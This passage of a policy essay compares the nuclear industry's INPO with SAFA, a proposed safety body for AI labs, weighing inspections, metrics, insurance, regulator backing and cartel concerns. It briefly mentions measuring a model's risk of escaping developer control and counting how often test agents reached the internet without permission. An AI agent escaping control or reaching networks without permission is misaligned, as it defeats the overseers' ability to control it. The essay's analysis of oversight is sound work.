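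### INPO and the nuclear operators

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. Operators there made a similar mistake without serious damage, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

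By the end of 1979 the US nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. Roughly every two years it also sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies, who watch the plant's crews at work and grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

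INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the heads of the other companies learn them at a private annual meeting. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes embarrassment in front of these peers as a powerful source of pressure.

The grades also affect operators' costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, requires operators to carry property insurance. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A company could in theory leave INPO, but it would then struggle to get the insurance it needs to operate.

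The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its management. The company's president resigned and its chief executive retired in 1988.

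Performance improved across the industry. American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in 2002. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and some of the later gains had commercial causes. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) linked changes in the electricity market to a 10 per cent increase in reactors' operating efficiency.

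INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had caught the corrosion in time. Still, INPO's record is much more encouraging than Responsible Care's.

### Checking the labs against the conditions

Several differences could explain why INPO seems to have worked better:

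| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, partly by law | Yes, through public anger |
| Every company belongs | Yes | No |
| Skilled outsiders inspect | Yes, roughly every two years | Not required |
| Performance is measurable | Yes, for example by unplanned shutdowns | Yes, but the codes covered management practices rather than emissions |
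| Failure is costly | Yes, through premiums and embarrassment | Rarely |
| A regulator backs the standards | Yes, the NRC could close a plant | Not directly, though pollution laws still applied |

Two industries can't prove which of these conditions are essential. But AI labs currently meet few of them fully.

An accident at one lab affects the others. The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to review its own tests and increased the pressure to regulate every lab. But labs compete for customers, whereas a nuclear company in the 1980s usually had a local monopoly and couldn't win a neighbour's customers after an accident. If a scandal drives customers from OpenAI to Anthropic, the new business may matter more to Anthropic than the harm to the industry's reputation.

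Reactor owners also share some of the financial cost of accidents. If one plant has an accident, the Price-Anderson Act can require the owner of every other reactor to pay more than $150 million per reactor towards the damage. No similar fund exists for AI catastrophes, but Congress could create one, which would give each lab a direct reason to worry about its rivals' safety.

Oil companies are a closer comparison because they also compete. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled partly on INPO. It said the institute should be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, but the industry created its Center for Offshore Safety inside that lobby.

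SAFA has three known founders. Meta's chief executive opposed the idea, and no Chinese developer is reported to be involved, so attackers could still use capable models from outside the group. There are so few American labs that all of them could conceivably join, but that would probably require a law or a strong commercial incentive.

Nuclear operators can let another operator's engineers inspect their control rooms because the other operator has little to gain from what they see, but a lab could not safely let a rival's researchers inspect an unreleased model. SAFA would need its own experts or outside auditors, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns that expertise is increasingly concentrated inside the companies. Access is also a problem because labs currently grant it one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. When METR's staff investigated the Hugging Face break-in,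 OpenAI limited them to a single week of events.

The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed would be more like INPO's inspectors. Anthropic has begun working with some, so this may be the easiest condition for the labs to meet. But a lab can withdraw access it gave voluntarily, and it would be most tempted to do so when the evaluators were about to find something embarrassing.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns are easy to count, but nobody has an equally good measure of how likely a model is to escape its developer's control. SAFA could start from the labs' own safety frameworks, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says these have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or clear decision authority. An auditor can't easily check whether a lab has kept a risk "acceptable" if the lab hasn't defined the term.

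SAFA could already measure how many days outside testers had with a model, how quickly a lab fixed the flaws they reported, and how often its test agents reached the internet without permission. These figures wouldn't measure the risk of catastrophe, but unplanned reactor shutdowns didn't directly measure the risk of a meltdown either.

**Penalties.** The White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, shows the problem with voluntary promises. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the accord isn't legally binding. Insurance could provide a stronger incentive if insurers charged a lab more for a poor SAFA grade. Reactor owners must carry insurance, but no comparable federal law applies to frontier labs, so a lab that disliked its premium could go without cover.

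A nuclear operator knew that ignoring INPO could bring stricter attention from the NRC, but a lab that ignored SAFA would face no comparable federal regulator unless Congress passed one of the bills now before it. The US government can still stop a model when it wants to. In June, export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, which Axios counts as one of two cases of "improvised regulation" last summer. The possibility of another intervention may encourage labs to cooperate, but it does little to support a particular standard.

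### Whether the body would protect its founders

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails. The Straits Times reports that his objection was about who would write the rules, who could take part and whom the rules would serve. According to 李, some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers.

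The founders can reply that their rules would apply to them first. Hassabis proposed exempting every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and giving open-source representatives seats on the board. Any organisation whose model met the benchmarks could become a "Frontier Lab". Most open-weight developers would also avoid the cost of SAFA's evaluations if they were left out of its first round.

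But developers left out of the first round may also have no say in rules that later apply to them. Suppose SAFA sets its threshold at 80 points on a benchmark, and a start-up's new model scores 82. The start-up must pay for audits and a 30-day review designed by companies that already have hundreds of safety staff. If passing the review became a condition of selling in the United States, as Hassabis eventually wants, those companies would have helped decide when their competitor could enter the market.

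A body that depends on its members' money could also be too lenient with them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to credit-rating agencies, which earned fees from the companies whose securities they rated. Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

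The council's remedy is to have only funders from outside the industry pay for writing the rules that define "safe" and "tested", while labs help pay for shared testing equipment. This would weaken the link between funding the body and writing its rules. However, those outside funders would have to be found, and the rule-writers would still need advice from people who understand the labs' models.

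Critics of SAFA have interests of their own. Cohere competes with the founders, and Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies expand quickly. The critics' and founders' motives don't determine whether the objection is right or the standards are necessary.

How SAFA treats its founders would be better evidence than either side's promises. It could publish how many of their models failed its tests, what the labs had to fix, and how long each release was delayed. FINRA names the firms it punishes. INPO keeps its grades private because operators speak more frankly that way, but the public can read many of the NRC's inspection reports. No federal agency publishes comparable reports on AI labs. If SAFA kept its findings secret, outsiders would have little evidence besides the founders' word that it had ever held one of them back.
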